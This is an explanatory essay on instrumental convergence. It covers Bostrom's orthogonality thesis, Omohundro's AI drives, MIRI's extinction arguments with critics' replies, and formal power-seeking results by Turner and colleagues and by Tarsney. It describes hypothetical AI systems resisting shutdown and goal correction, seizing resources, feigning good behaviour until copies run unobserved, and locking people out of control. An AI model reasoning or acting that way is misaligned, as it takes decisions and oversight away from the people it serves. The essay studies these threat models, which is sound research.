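# Instrumental convergence and whether indifferent optimizers would subordinate people

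## What it means for an optimizer to be indifferent to people

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different ultimate aims have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. Philosophers and computer scientists developed it while thinking about advanced artificial intelligence. It matters mostly because people hold resources and can switch machines off, so a machine with a harmless purpose might come into conflict with them without any ill will. Much of the dispute over whether it would depends on what it means for the machine to be *indifferent* to people. The word is easy to misread as "unaware of them" or "content to leave them alone".

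### Optimizers and what they aim at

An optimizer is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by assuming that it chooses whatever scores highest on some objective, which is the rule that assigns the scores. For example, a car's navigation system selects the route to the airport that takes the fewest minutes, and scenery does not affect its choice. The definition applies regardless of how the system works inside. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal through the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. An optimizer also does not need feelings, because "goal" and "pursue" are shorthand for a pattern of behaviour.

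Optimizers usually have to choose without knowing what will happen. The standard account of how to do that is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates with an umbrella. Utility is a number for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. To score an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that act, and add up the results:

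EU(act) = Σ P(outcome given act) × U(outcome)

Suppose the chance of rain is 60%. A walker who takes an umbrella stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 to her in any weather. If she leaves it at home, she ends up either wet (worth 0) or dry and unencumbered (worth 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If being dry but encumbered is worth 4, being wet 2, and being dry and unencumbered 8, she ranks the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. These utilities need not be selfish. If she prefers giving money to charity over spending it on dinners, her utilities will reflect that.

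An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. When a woman buys a train ticket to see her mother, the visit is her final goal, or close to it, and getting the ticket is an instrumental one. If her mother decides to come to her instead, she no longer needs the ticket.

### The weight on human welfare

Write an agent's objective as

score = goal achieved + w × human welfare

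where w is the weight on how people fare. If w is negative, the agent is hostile: harm to people raises its score, and it has reason to pursue harm for its own sake. If w is zero, it is indifferent. If w is positive, it cares. The stock example of a zero weight is the paperclip maximizer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible.

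Economists have long put the same kind of weight into models of human beings. The simplest case in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* adds a person's own payoff to θ times the other person's payoff, with θ positive for gratitude and negative for resentment. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gave each player in a laboratory game a coefficient between −1 and 1, and called players altruistic, selfish or spiteful according to its sign. In one of his games, a first player demands a share of $10 and a second player accepts or refuses; a refusal leaves both with nothing. A second player who put no weight on the other's payoff would accept any demand below $10. Real players often refuse ungenerous demands, so they are giving up money to make the other person worse off. Levine found that fixed weights could not fit the data, so he let a player's weight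 also depend on how spiteful the opponent seemed. An indifferent agent never gives up any of its own payoff to hurt or spare anyone.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an optimizer whose goal is power output has to choose among three plans for a hydroelectric dam.

| Plan | Power | Human welfare | Score if w = −0.1 | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
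| Build a smaller dam above the village | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Flood the village | 11 | −100 | 21 | **11** | 1 |
| Flood the village and spend power on ruining the next one | 9 | −200 | **29** | 9 | −11 |

The hostile planner accepts less power in order to cause more misery. The indifferent planner floods the village to gain one more unit of output, and would have left it alone if the upper site had yielded 12. The planners have different motives, but the villagers lose their homes either way.

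A positive weight on people's welfare does not guarantee their safety. With w = 0.001, the planner cares a little about the villagers but still floods the village, because the larger dam scores 10.9 and the smaller one scores 10. In this example, the planner chooses the smaller dam only if w exceeds 0.01. The formula also counts only welfare, but people want other things too, such as a say in their own affairs. A fully indifferent agent has no *moral reference point*, which is anything in an agent's objective that makes people count for their own sake, whether that is their welfare, their wishes or their rights.

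### Indifference is not inattention

Setting w to zero removes people from the optimizer's objective, but the optimizer still takes them into account when it predicts outcomes. What people do affects the probability in the expected-utility formula that a given act leads to a given outcome. Similarly, a property developer who places no value on newts may still commission a careful survey of the newts in a pond, because newts can delay planning permission.

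Omohundro (2016) applies this to machines in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, arguing that if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try not to be turned off. The robot's objective doesn't include the person standing next to the plug, but she may affect whether it achieves that objective more than anything else does. A capable enough robot would therefore have reason to learn her habits and what might persuade her not to pull the plug.

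An agent that is indifferent to people can still act against them deliberately, either because they are in its way or because it can use them. Bostrom (2012) made both points in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the second point in an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reprinted. Yudkowsky wrote that a paperclip maximizer does not hate you, but it could turn your atoms into paperclips, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost, namely the paperclips it could have made from you.

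Using people as means can also look like kindness. Bostrom grants that someone might set things up so that an agent with an alien goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, does best by promoting human welfare. The agent would treat people well only because this served its goal, and if it later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, its conduct would change at once. Decent behaviour can therefore distinguish an agent that cares about people from an indifferent one only when decency is not the best way to reach the goal.

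### Destruction, deprivation and management

People are subordinated when their choices no longer decide what happens to them, whether or not they are also harmed. Using the word loosely conflates outcomes that are very different for the people affected.

In the worst case, the optimizer kills people because they are in its way or because it has a use for the matter in their bodies. It might instead leave them alive but take the land, energy or water they depend on. They would then be like residents of a fishing village after a factory upstream has diverted the river, who can still vote on anything they like but can't affect the supply of fish by voting. Bostrom's pi-calculator, which has a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, could bring this about without killing anyone directly, although people would eventually die if it took enough resources.

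The remaining possibility is that people are safe, healthy and perhaps cheerful, but decide nothing. A resident of a comfortable nursing home who isn't allowed to leave or choose when to get up is in this position on a small scale. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes something close to it, a "false utopia" that people might now judge desirable but in which "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost". Bostrom does not specify which things, but self-government is an obvious candidate. He also lists fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation among the technologies that a superintelligence would probably develop. People whose motivations were controlled in this way might not object to having no say.

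The distinction matters because different objectives protect against different outcomes. A large positive weight on welfare gives an agent strong reason not to kill or impoverish people. It does not protect them from having their lives managed, and might even favour this if the agent expects them to choose badly on their own. An indifferent agent would keep people comfortable only while doing so helped, or at least did not hinder, its own objective. A machine that successfully resists being switched off has taken a decision away from people, even if nobody is hurt.

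### The two theses

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, as he states it in the 2012 paper, is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. On this view, something could be highly intelligent and still care about nothing but paperclips. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner.

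Bostrom grants some exceptions to his thesis, since a very simple mind may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is possible. It is not a forecast that machines will have strange goals, and it does not imply that designers could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. Bostrom does add that a machine that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Others deny that intelligence and moral concern are so independent.

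The *instrumental convergence thesis* concerns what such agents would do in pursuit of their goals. As Bostrom formulates it, attaining several things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many circumstances, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Money is an example in human life, since a person who wants to endow an orchestra and a person who wants to sail round the world would both like to have more of it first.

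Bostrom discusses five such values:

- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal;
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would work towards those instead;
- cognitive enhancement, or better reasoning and information;
- technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever it values;
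- resource acquisition.

The qualifiers "many" and "likely" matter in that formulation because there are exceptions. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that lacks the technology to exploit extra matter may not find it worth collecting. The thesis also predicts only what agents will seek, not the particular steps they will take to get it.

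### From paperclips to a general thesis

Most of these ideas were in print by 2003, though not yet in this form. Bostrom's paper of that year described a machine with an arbitrary goal that would resist any attempt to change that goal. It argued that if your top goal is X, turning yourself into someone who wants Y makes X less likely, so you will not rationally do it. Bostrom used this argument mainly as reassurance that a superintelligence that started out friendly would not want to stop being friendly.

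Omohundro made the argument more general by drawing on economics. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a conference paper that appeared in print in 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The reasoning in his AGI-08 lecture starts from incoherent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and ending up no better off by her own standards. A system able to rewrite itself has reason to remove such flaws, and in the limit it will behave like a maximizer of expected utility. It then has reason to protect its utility function from alteration, to protect itself, and to acquire space, time, matter and free energy. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) later gave the economic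 argument for acquiring resources, which is that most goals require physical and computational resources, and having more of them usually allows better outcomes.

Bostrom's 2012 paper separated and named two claims that the earlier work had tended to treat as one, the first about which minds are possible and the second about what they would have reason to do. He dropped the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might overcome. He observed that filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, though nobody has a drive to do it. He also put less weight on coherence than Omohundro had. An agent that does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping some of them, and removing them takes effort.

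Bostrom concluded only that nobody should assume a superintelligence with a goal like calculating pi would limit itself to activities that do not interfere with human interests. The stronger claim that it would harm people requires further premises about how much power it has and what its alternatives are.

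## The argument that indifference is enough

The argument is that an indifferent agent would hurt people even though it has no wish to. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any goal would seek some of the same things. People own some of these things and can get in the way of an agent seeking the others. If the agent's objective gives people no weight, nothing in that objective offsets the gain from pushing them aside.

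Proponents of the argument draw conclusions of different strength, and Bostrom's warning is the most cautious. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* predicts that the net effect of the drives will probably be quite negative unless designers put "prosocial terms" into the utility function. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, is far more confident. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement.

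### Five goals that serve almost any other

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, compares four final goals: making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a button pressed for as long as possible, and having thinking beings enjoy themselves. The best plan for each would differ, but all four would probably involve moving matter and energy efficiently. The button is a useful test because keeping it pressed seems to require so little. Together with Bostrom's example of a system that calculates the digits of pi, it shows how his five instrumental goals arise from unrelated purposes.

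Omohundro's argument that the chess robot would try to survive applies equally to the pi-calculator and the button-presser. Bostrom adds that the goal must extend some way into the future. The machine itself need not survive if something else will go on pursuing its goal. A program that can copy itself may lose little when one copy is destroyed, so *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* predicts that such systems will spread copies over distant sites, since damage tends to be local. The incentive to survive can also reverse. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, if two AIs have the same goal, the weaker one may do best by destroying itself and leaving the stronger one to pursue it.

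The second goal is to keep the same final goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* predicts that the chess robot would resist an engineer who wants it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But an agent might change its final goal when doing so serves the old one. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify the change, if nobody would deal with it otherwise. An impoverished system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might agree to a partial rewrite to avoid destruction.

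Developers improve AI systems by finding faults and correcting them. MIRI concludes that if a system became powerful before it had the right goal, it would have reason to subvert this correction.

The pi-calculator could use resources for processors and electricity, and the button-presser could use them for spare parts, walls and guards. Bostrom considers the objection that people accumulate wealth largely for status, so a machine with no society to impress might stop at a modest amount. He replies that with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, including backups and defences. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space, as the button-presser does, could use material from elsewhere to fortify it. Expansion might also take few resources, since one self-reproducing spacecraft could begin settling a large part of the observable universe. Impatience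 would not necessarily stop the agent either. If it discounts what a probe will bring back in a hundred million years, it discounts the resources used to launch that probe by the same factor.

Better thinking helps the pi-calculator find faster algorithms and helps the button-presser foresee earthquakes and burglars. Decision theorists measure the value of information as the expected utility of the best choice with it, minus that of the best choice without it. When the walker with the umbrella knew only that rain had a 60% chance, her best choice had an expected utility of 5. With a perfect forecast she would take the umbrella only on wet days, which raises her expected utility to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, so the forecast is worth 2 to her. In this simple model information never has a negative value, because she can always ignore it. Bostrom warns that the model leaves out the time and resources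 needed to gather and store knowledge. He cites the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in at least one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence.

Better technology could let the pi-calculator compute more digits per kilowatt-hour and the button-presser build a tougher housing for its button. Each agent must weigh these benefits against the time and resources needed to develop the technology and learn to use it. Whether a technology is better also depends on whose goals it serves. Bostrom notes that mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but that handloom weavers had good reasons to oppose them. People could likewise have good reasons to oppose most of what a pi-calculator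 would count as progress.

In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to favour plans that are more likely to succeed, and faster plans, because less can go wrong in a week than in a century. They expect it to favour plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions, too. Of all the claims about convergence, this one leads most directly to subordination. The agent has to predict every decision it leaves to a person, and it may predict wrongly. Taking the decision away removes that uncertainty, even if the person would have cooperated.

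Bostrom's thesis uses the phrase "wide range" of goals informally, and mathematicians have since tried to establish how wide that range is. His arguments and exceptions imply that an agent has some reason to seek each of the five things, but how strong that reason is depends on the agent's circumstances.

### Three routes from those goals to harm

People hold resources that the agent can use. MIRI points out that people need a steady supply of air, sunlight, water and food to survive, and that these are all matter or energy that almost any other project could use too. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder among the ways to obtain what others have. An indifferent agent would choose among these by how many resources each would take and how risky it is, since its objective doesn't count any of them as morally wrong.

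*Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of the book's supplement, argues that the agent would not keep people healthy for their work, because human beings are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. MIRI compares them to horses after the invention of the automobile. Once people had better ways to do the work, horses survived only as far as people were fond of them. The comparison supports the limited point that usefulness protects someone only while nothing more useful is available. It does not settle how soon machines would outdo people at everything, or how much it would take to replace them.

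Even if people owned nothing worth taking, an indifferent AI would have a second reason to act against them, because they can interfere with its goal. MIRI imagines an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill, and observes that a person in its way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall. Unlike a wall, though, a person can plan and try again. By the reasoning in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a chess robot that predicts a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it has an instrumental goal of stopping him permanently, and nothing in its utility function gives a negative weight to murder.

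People who could not defeat a superintelligence might still build another one with different goals. The first machine would then have to share the universe's resources, or it might be destroyed. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this threat as urgent for the first machine, because its deadline depends on how soon people could finish the rival. They think the pressure might drive a young AI to act before it was ready.

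This argument supports the conclusion that the agent would subordinate people, but it needs a further step to conclude that the agent would kill them. The agent needs people to be unable to interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, expect it to make sure that nobody can detonate nuclear weapons near its infrastructure, and disarming people would achieve that just as well as killing them. MIRI supplies the further step by arguing that an agent with an easy way to eliminate all its rivals permanently would probably take it. That step depends on whether killing people is easier or more reliable than disarming them.

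The threat of interference also gives the agent a reason to behave well while people can still stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to avoid anything that would arouse suspicion until it has copies running out of sight. This makes the argument hard to test, because both they and someone who thought the system harmless would predict that a weak system will behave well. Bad behaviour would be more informative.

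The remaining route requires no plan concerning people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." MIRI describes self-replicating machinery that spreads exponentially and gives off waste and heat, and suggests that the Earth could become uninhabitable within a few months. MIRI offers this timescale as a possibility and does not derive it. The timescale depends on how fast the machinery doubles. If it doubled every week, it would grow about a millionfold in twenty weeks. If it doubled every two years, the same growth would take forty years, and people would have time to react. The route does not depend on that speed, though, because a slow poisoning of the air is also a side effect that the objective does not include.

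The three routes are partly independent, so an objection that blocks one leaves the others open. People with no useful property could still build a rival machine. People who could not build anything would still drink water that a factory could use for cooling. If the agent took its water and metals from elsewhere, its waste heat would still reach people. But an agent that gave enough weight to what people want, or that was too weak to act on a large scale, would not take any of these routes.

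### Dividing a hundred units

A small model shows the part that indifference plays. Suppose an agent has 100 units of a resource to divide between its goal and people. Each unit it spends on the goal earns one point. People receive *h* units, and their welfare is the natural logarithm of *h*, so that every doubling of their share improves their lives by the same amount, about 0.69. With *w* again standing for the weight on human welfare,

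score = (100 − h) + w × ln h

If *w* is zero, the second term disappears and the score is 100 − *h*. The agent scores 90 by leaving people ten units, 99 by leaving them one, and 100 by leaving them nothing, so it leaves them nothing. In this model, people's welfare falls without limit as their share approaches zero. The agent could prevent that by giving up a little output, but it doesn't because their welfare has no weight in its score.

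If *w* is below zero, both terms push the same way. The table uses *w* = −1 for the hostile agent.

| People's share (h) | Their welfare (ln h) | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 90 | 87.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 99.9 | 102.20 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 99.99 | 104.60 |

The hostile agent's score keeps rising as *h* shrinks, so it also leaves people nothing. The two agents therefore produce the same final division.

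The two agents behave differently when harming people does nothing for the goal. Suppose people keep one unit where the agent cannot extract it, but the agent can spend its own units to destroy nine-tenths of it, which would lower people's welfare by 2.30. The hostile agent would spend up to 2.30 units to do this, and the indifferent agent would spend none. They also differ if collecting people's last unit takes 1.2 units. The indifferent agent leaves it because it is worth only one point, while the hostile agent would spend everything it had to collect it, if necessary.

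An indifferent agent will still harm people as a means to its goal. Imagine that it has all 100 units, and that people have a 5% chance of switching it off before it produces anything. Its expected score is then 95. If it can use two units to shut people out of the control room, it is certain to score 98. It does so for the same reason that a shopkeeper locks the shop, and people can no longer decide whether to switch it off.

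### What the argument has to assume

The model has four premises: the agent's goal is open-ended, the agent is capable enough to use the resource as it likes, its objective gives no weight to people, and no easier way to succeed would leave them unharmed.

A goal is open-ended if an agent can always use more resources to achieve it a little better. Bostrom argues that even making exactly 32 paperclips can become such a goal, because an agent that maximizes expected utility is never quite sure that it has 32 paperclips that meet the specification. If one more inspection raises its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, the gain is only 0.0009 of the value of success, but an agent with no better use for its resources will carry out that inspection, and then another. This argument assumes that the agent gives up nothing relevant to its goal by running extra tests. An objective that penalized all resource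 use would soon stop the inspections, and so would a rule that told the agent to halt at 99.9%. The LessWrong Wiki lists using as few resources as possible among the goals that would limit an AI's growth.

Existing programs often fail to meet this premise for a simpler reason. A conventional chess program chooses among legal chess moves, and no legal move disables a power switch. Omohundro, however, was writing about sufficiently advanced systems. The chess robot in his examples can act on the whole world, and its goal just happens to be chess. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, interprets him as making a claim about the kind of AI that already existed, which the conventional chess program would refute.

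MIRI expects future systems to be more like the robot than the program because companies want AI that can complete long projects in a world full of surprises, and such a system needs a disposition to get around obstacles. MIRI compares it to Stockfish, a leading chess program that changes its tactics whenever its opponent interferes but always keeps playing to win. This is good evidence that such systems will be persistent, but a persistent agent can still have a goal it can finish, like a builder who is stubborn about completing a house and then goes home. Yudkowsky and Soares also answer this by picturing a superintelligence that cares about anything from a hundred to ten million strange things. If even one of those wants can never be satisfied, the agent always has a use for more resources.

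The agent in the model simply allocates the hundred units, but a real agent would have to be capable of getting them while people resisted. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* likens the chess robot to a human sociopath and notes that laws and enforcement usually keep sociopaths from doing harm. That works because society is stronger than any one sociopath. MIRI argues that society would not be stronger than a superintelligence, which it compares to at least a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Such a nation would do nearly two centuries of thinking in a week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up by the same factor, but expects fast thinkers to find ways to need fewer of them.

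Many critics focus on this step. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Developers could guard their systems more tightly and have cheap AI models monitor the capable ones, and an AI that tried to seize power might face billions of other competent AI agents. A commenter on *The problem*, the version of MIRI's text on the forum LessWrong, complained that it relies on a very fast takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slower rise would not refute the argument, but it would give people more chances to catch and correct a system before it was strong enough to resist.

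The premise that people have no weight assumes more than it seems to, because training on human writing and human approval might well leave an AI with *some* concern for people. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that approximate concern would not be enough. An AI with something like a conservationist's concern for humanity might preserve people but alter them to suit its own preferences, much as people who love nature might still remove its more agonising parasites. They call caring about people in the right way a narrow target, and doubt that present methods can hit it. Their main evidence is an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream. Kraus replies that no engineer supervised evolution, paused it to run tests, or changed it when the results were bad. AI developers can do all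 of that, though it helps only if the tests reveal what a system would do once it had real power.

Even if the other three premises hold, the agent harms people only when its highest-scoring plan does. It might do better by trading with them or working around them, although *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that nothing in economics makes trade always more profitable than taking. Greater capability makes overpowering people easier, and so makes taking more attractive, but it also makes people less of a threat, which weakens the agent's reason to act against them. MIRI allows for this second effect in its side-effect route, where a superintelligence too powerful to regard people as a threat could still wipe them out simply by using up what is around them.

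## What can be proved about agents whose goals are unknown

To measure how wide Bostrom's "wide range" of final goals is, one has to specify the possible goals, how to count them, and what choices the agent faces. Researchers have done this differently, and their results are compatible, though they can look contradictory. In one model, an agent with an unknown goal will probably avoid shutdown. In another, given any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is shutting down. The harder dispute is whether counting goals reveals anything about the machines that people actually build.

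### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or go down a corridor and settle permanently in one of three rooms. Its designers gave each of these four outcomes a different score: 10, 5, 2 or 0. An observer doesn't know which outcome got which score. There are 24 ways to assign the scores. In six of them, being off gets the 10, so the robot switches itself off. In the other 18, one of the rooms gets the 10, so the robot stays on. If all 24 are equally likely, staying on is best in 3 cases out of 4.

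The best outcome is more likely to be one that requires the robot to stay on, because three of the outcomes do and only one requires it to be off. This holds even if the robot has no survival instinct.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward. Turner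 and colleagues treated the agent's reward function as unknown and asked which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions it might have.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent could do on average:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best achievable value from s − reward at s]

The average is over the possible reward functions. Subtracting the reward at s excludes what the agent receives for its current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each of the robot's four outcomes has an independent reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A robot that is off has no choice about its reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. A robot in the corridor can pick the best of three rooms, and the highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so its POWER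 is 3/4.

These figures depend on the assumed distribution of rewards. If an observer were certain that the robot's only reward came from being off, the off state would have the highest POWER of all. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting versions favour each option. One option beats another for "most" reward functions if, whatever function they start from, at least as many versions favour it as favour the other. They apply the same test to probability distributions over reward functions. If the robot's four states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, staying on is favoured in 18 versions and being off in 6.

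The proof pairs versions of the reward function. Whenever a version makes the off switch best, swapping the rewards of "off" and room A produces another version that makes staying on best. Staying on is therefore best in at least as many versions as the off switch is, and rooms B and C add more. Turner and colleagues use this method to prove that agents which maximize average reward over an unlimited future tend not to end up in any particular terminal state (one they can never leave) when they could end up elsewhere. In Pac-Man, for example, steering away from a ghost that would kill the player is better under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

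The result depends on how much the robot values future reward. At γ = 0 it considers only the next step, so it compares the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the corridor. If the observer has no reason to expect either reward to be higher, both choices are equally likely from the observer's point of view.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only optimal behaviour in a finite world that the agent can observe completely, although they expect the main conclusions to extend further. They also note that in some environments, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The theorems count every shuffled version of a reward function once, but this does not mean that every version is equally likely, and designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and colleagues only conjecture, by extrapolation, that optimal agents would accumulate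 resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

### Which kinds of power attract almost any agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent's success is a sum of rewards collected step by step, but many goals don't have that form. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) allows the agent to have any preferences over final outcomes. The agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, a list of probabilities for those outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

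Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, which he admits is a substantive assumption. He also treats the agent's utilities as random to reflect an observer's ignorance of them. The observer has no reason to expect any outcome to be worth more to the agent than another. Any pattern of utilities is possible, but the agent almost certainly does not value every outcome equally, since it would then have no goal.

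He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence for a choice between two options. Power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to take the more powerful option as the other, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to take the more powerful option, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. The strength of convergence depends on which of four precise definitions of "a wider range of lotteries" is used.

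| Sense of "more power" | What it requires | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The larger set contains every lottery in the smaller set, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | The larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | Strict |

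When one option offers everything another does and more, convergence on it is strict but not absolute. Suppose one free train ticket is valid only to Leeds and another is valid to Leeds or York. A traveller who prefers York takes the second. A traveller who prefers Leeds has no reason to choose between them and tosses a coin. If the two preferences are equally common, travellers choose the second, more powerful ticket three times in four. No traveller is worse off with it, but the half who prefer Leeds gain nothing from being able to go to York.

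Interiority guarantees that every agent with a preference between outcomes gains. Tarsney's example is an all-purpose resource, such as money or computing power, which might improve an agent's chances at whatever it attempts. If an agent prefers at least one outcome to another, the resource lets it shift a little probability towards the one it prefers. It will therefore almost certainly take the resource, and would accept a small enough risk to get it. Under mere inclusion, an agent may be unwilling to run any risk, like the traveller who only wants to go to Leeds.

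Permuted inclusion is closer to the ordinary idea of power, because it measures how much an agent can do regardless of which outcomes it can bring about. But it guarantees only weak convergence. Tarsney shows this with a case that a drinks machine can illustrate. The upper button gives tea with probability 1/2, coffee with probability 1/3 and water with probability 1/6. The lower button lets the customer choose between two lotteries. One gives tea with probability 1/3, coffee with 1/2 and water with 1/6, and the other gives tea with 1/6, coffee with 2/3 and water with 1/6. If tea and coffee swap labels, the upper button's lottery becomes the first of these two, so the lower button confers more power in this sense. Yet anyone who prefers tea presses the upper button and anyone who prefers coffee presses the lower one, so a random customer is equally likely to press either. The extra lottery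 is useless to tea drinkers, and coffee drinkers would have chosen the lower button without it. Permuted interiority restores strict convergence by requiring the larger set to extend beyond the relabeled smaller set in every direction. Even strict convergence is not absolute, because an agent may happen to like precisely the outcomes that the less powerful option offers.

These results support some of Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers at least everything that destruction does. Similarly, having free information, like the walker's weather forecast, offers at least everything that lacking it does. Tarsney finds the case for resources more tenuous, because a real resource rarely helps with every possible goal.

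The results are also hard to apply because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither option includes the other. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power, which would have to compare such pairs, can be convergent. His proof uses a pair of options, illustrated here with four outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

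An agent is easy to please if three outcomes are worth 1 to it and one is worth 0. It prefers the first option, which lets it remove the bad outcome for an expected utility of 1, to the second, which gives it at most 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, gets only 1/3 from the first option. It prefers the second, which raises its chance of getting the good outcome to 1/2. Someone who doesn't know how either kind of goal arises can't say which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

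This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could achieve near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Any agent, whether easy or hard to please, would value such power almost as much as it could value anything. It would turn the power down only if the alternative were already very good or seeking power had very large drawbacks. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world where many of them check each other's ambitions. The theorems are therefore most useful for prediction if machines have the overwhelming capability that MIRI expects. Critics such as Kraus doubt that they will, and the theorems don't show otherwise.

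Even if a machine had near-absolute power, it would not logically follow that people had none. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each can bring about any outcome, so they all have absolute power at once. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. An agent indifferent to people has no reason of its own to defer to them, so a conflict with them over land or electricity would be such a case. But neither Tarsney nor Turner and colleagues prove when an agent that seeks power would also take it from others.

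### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

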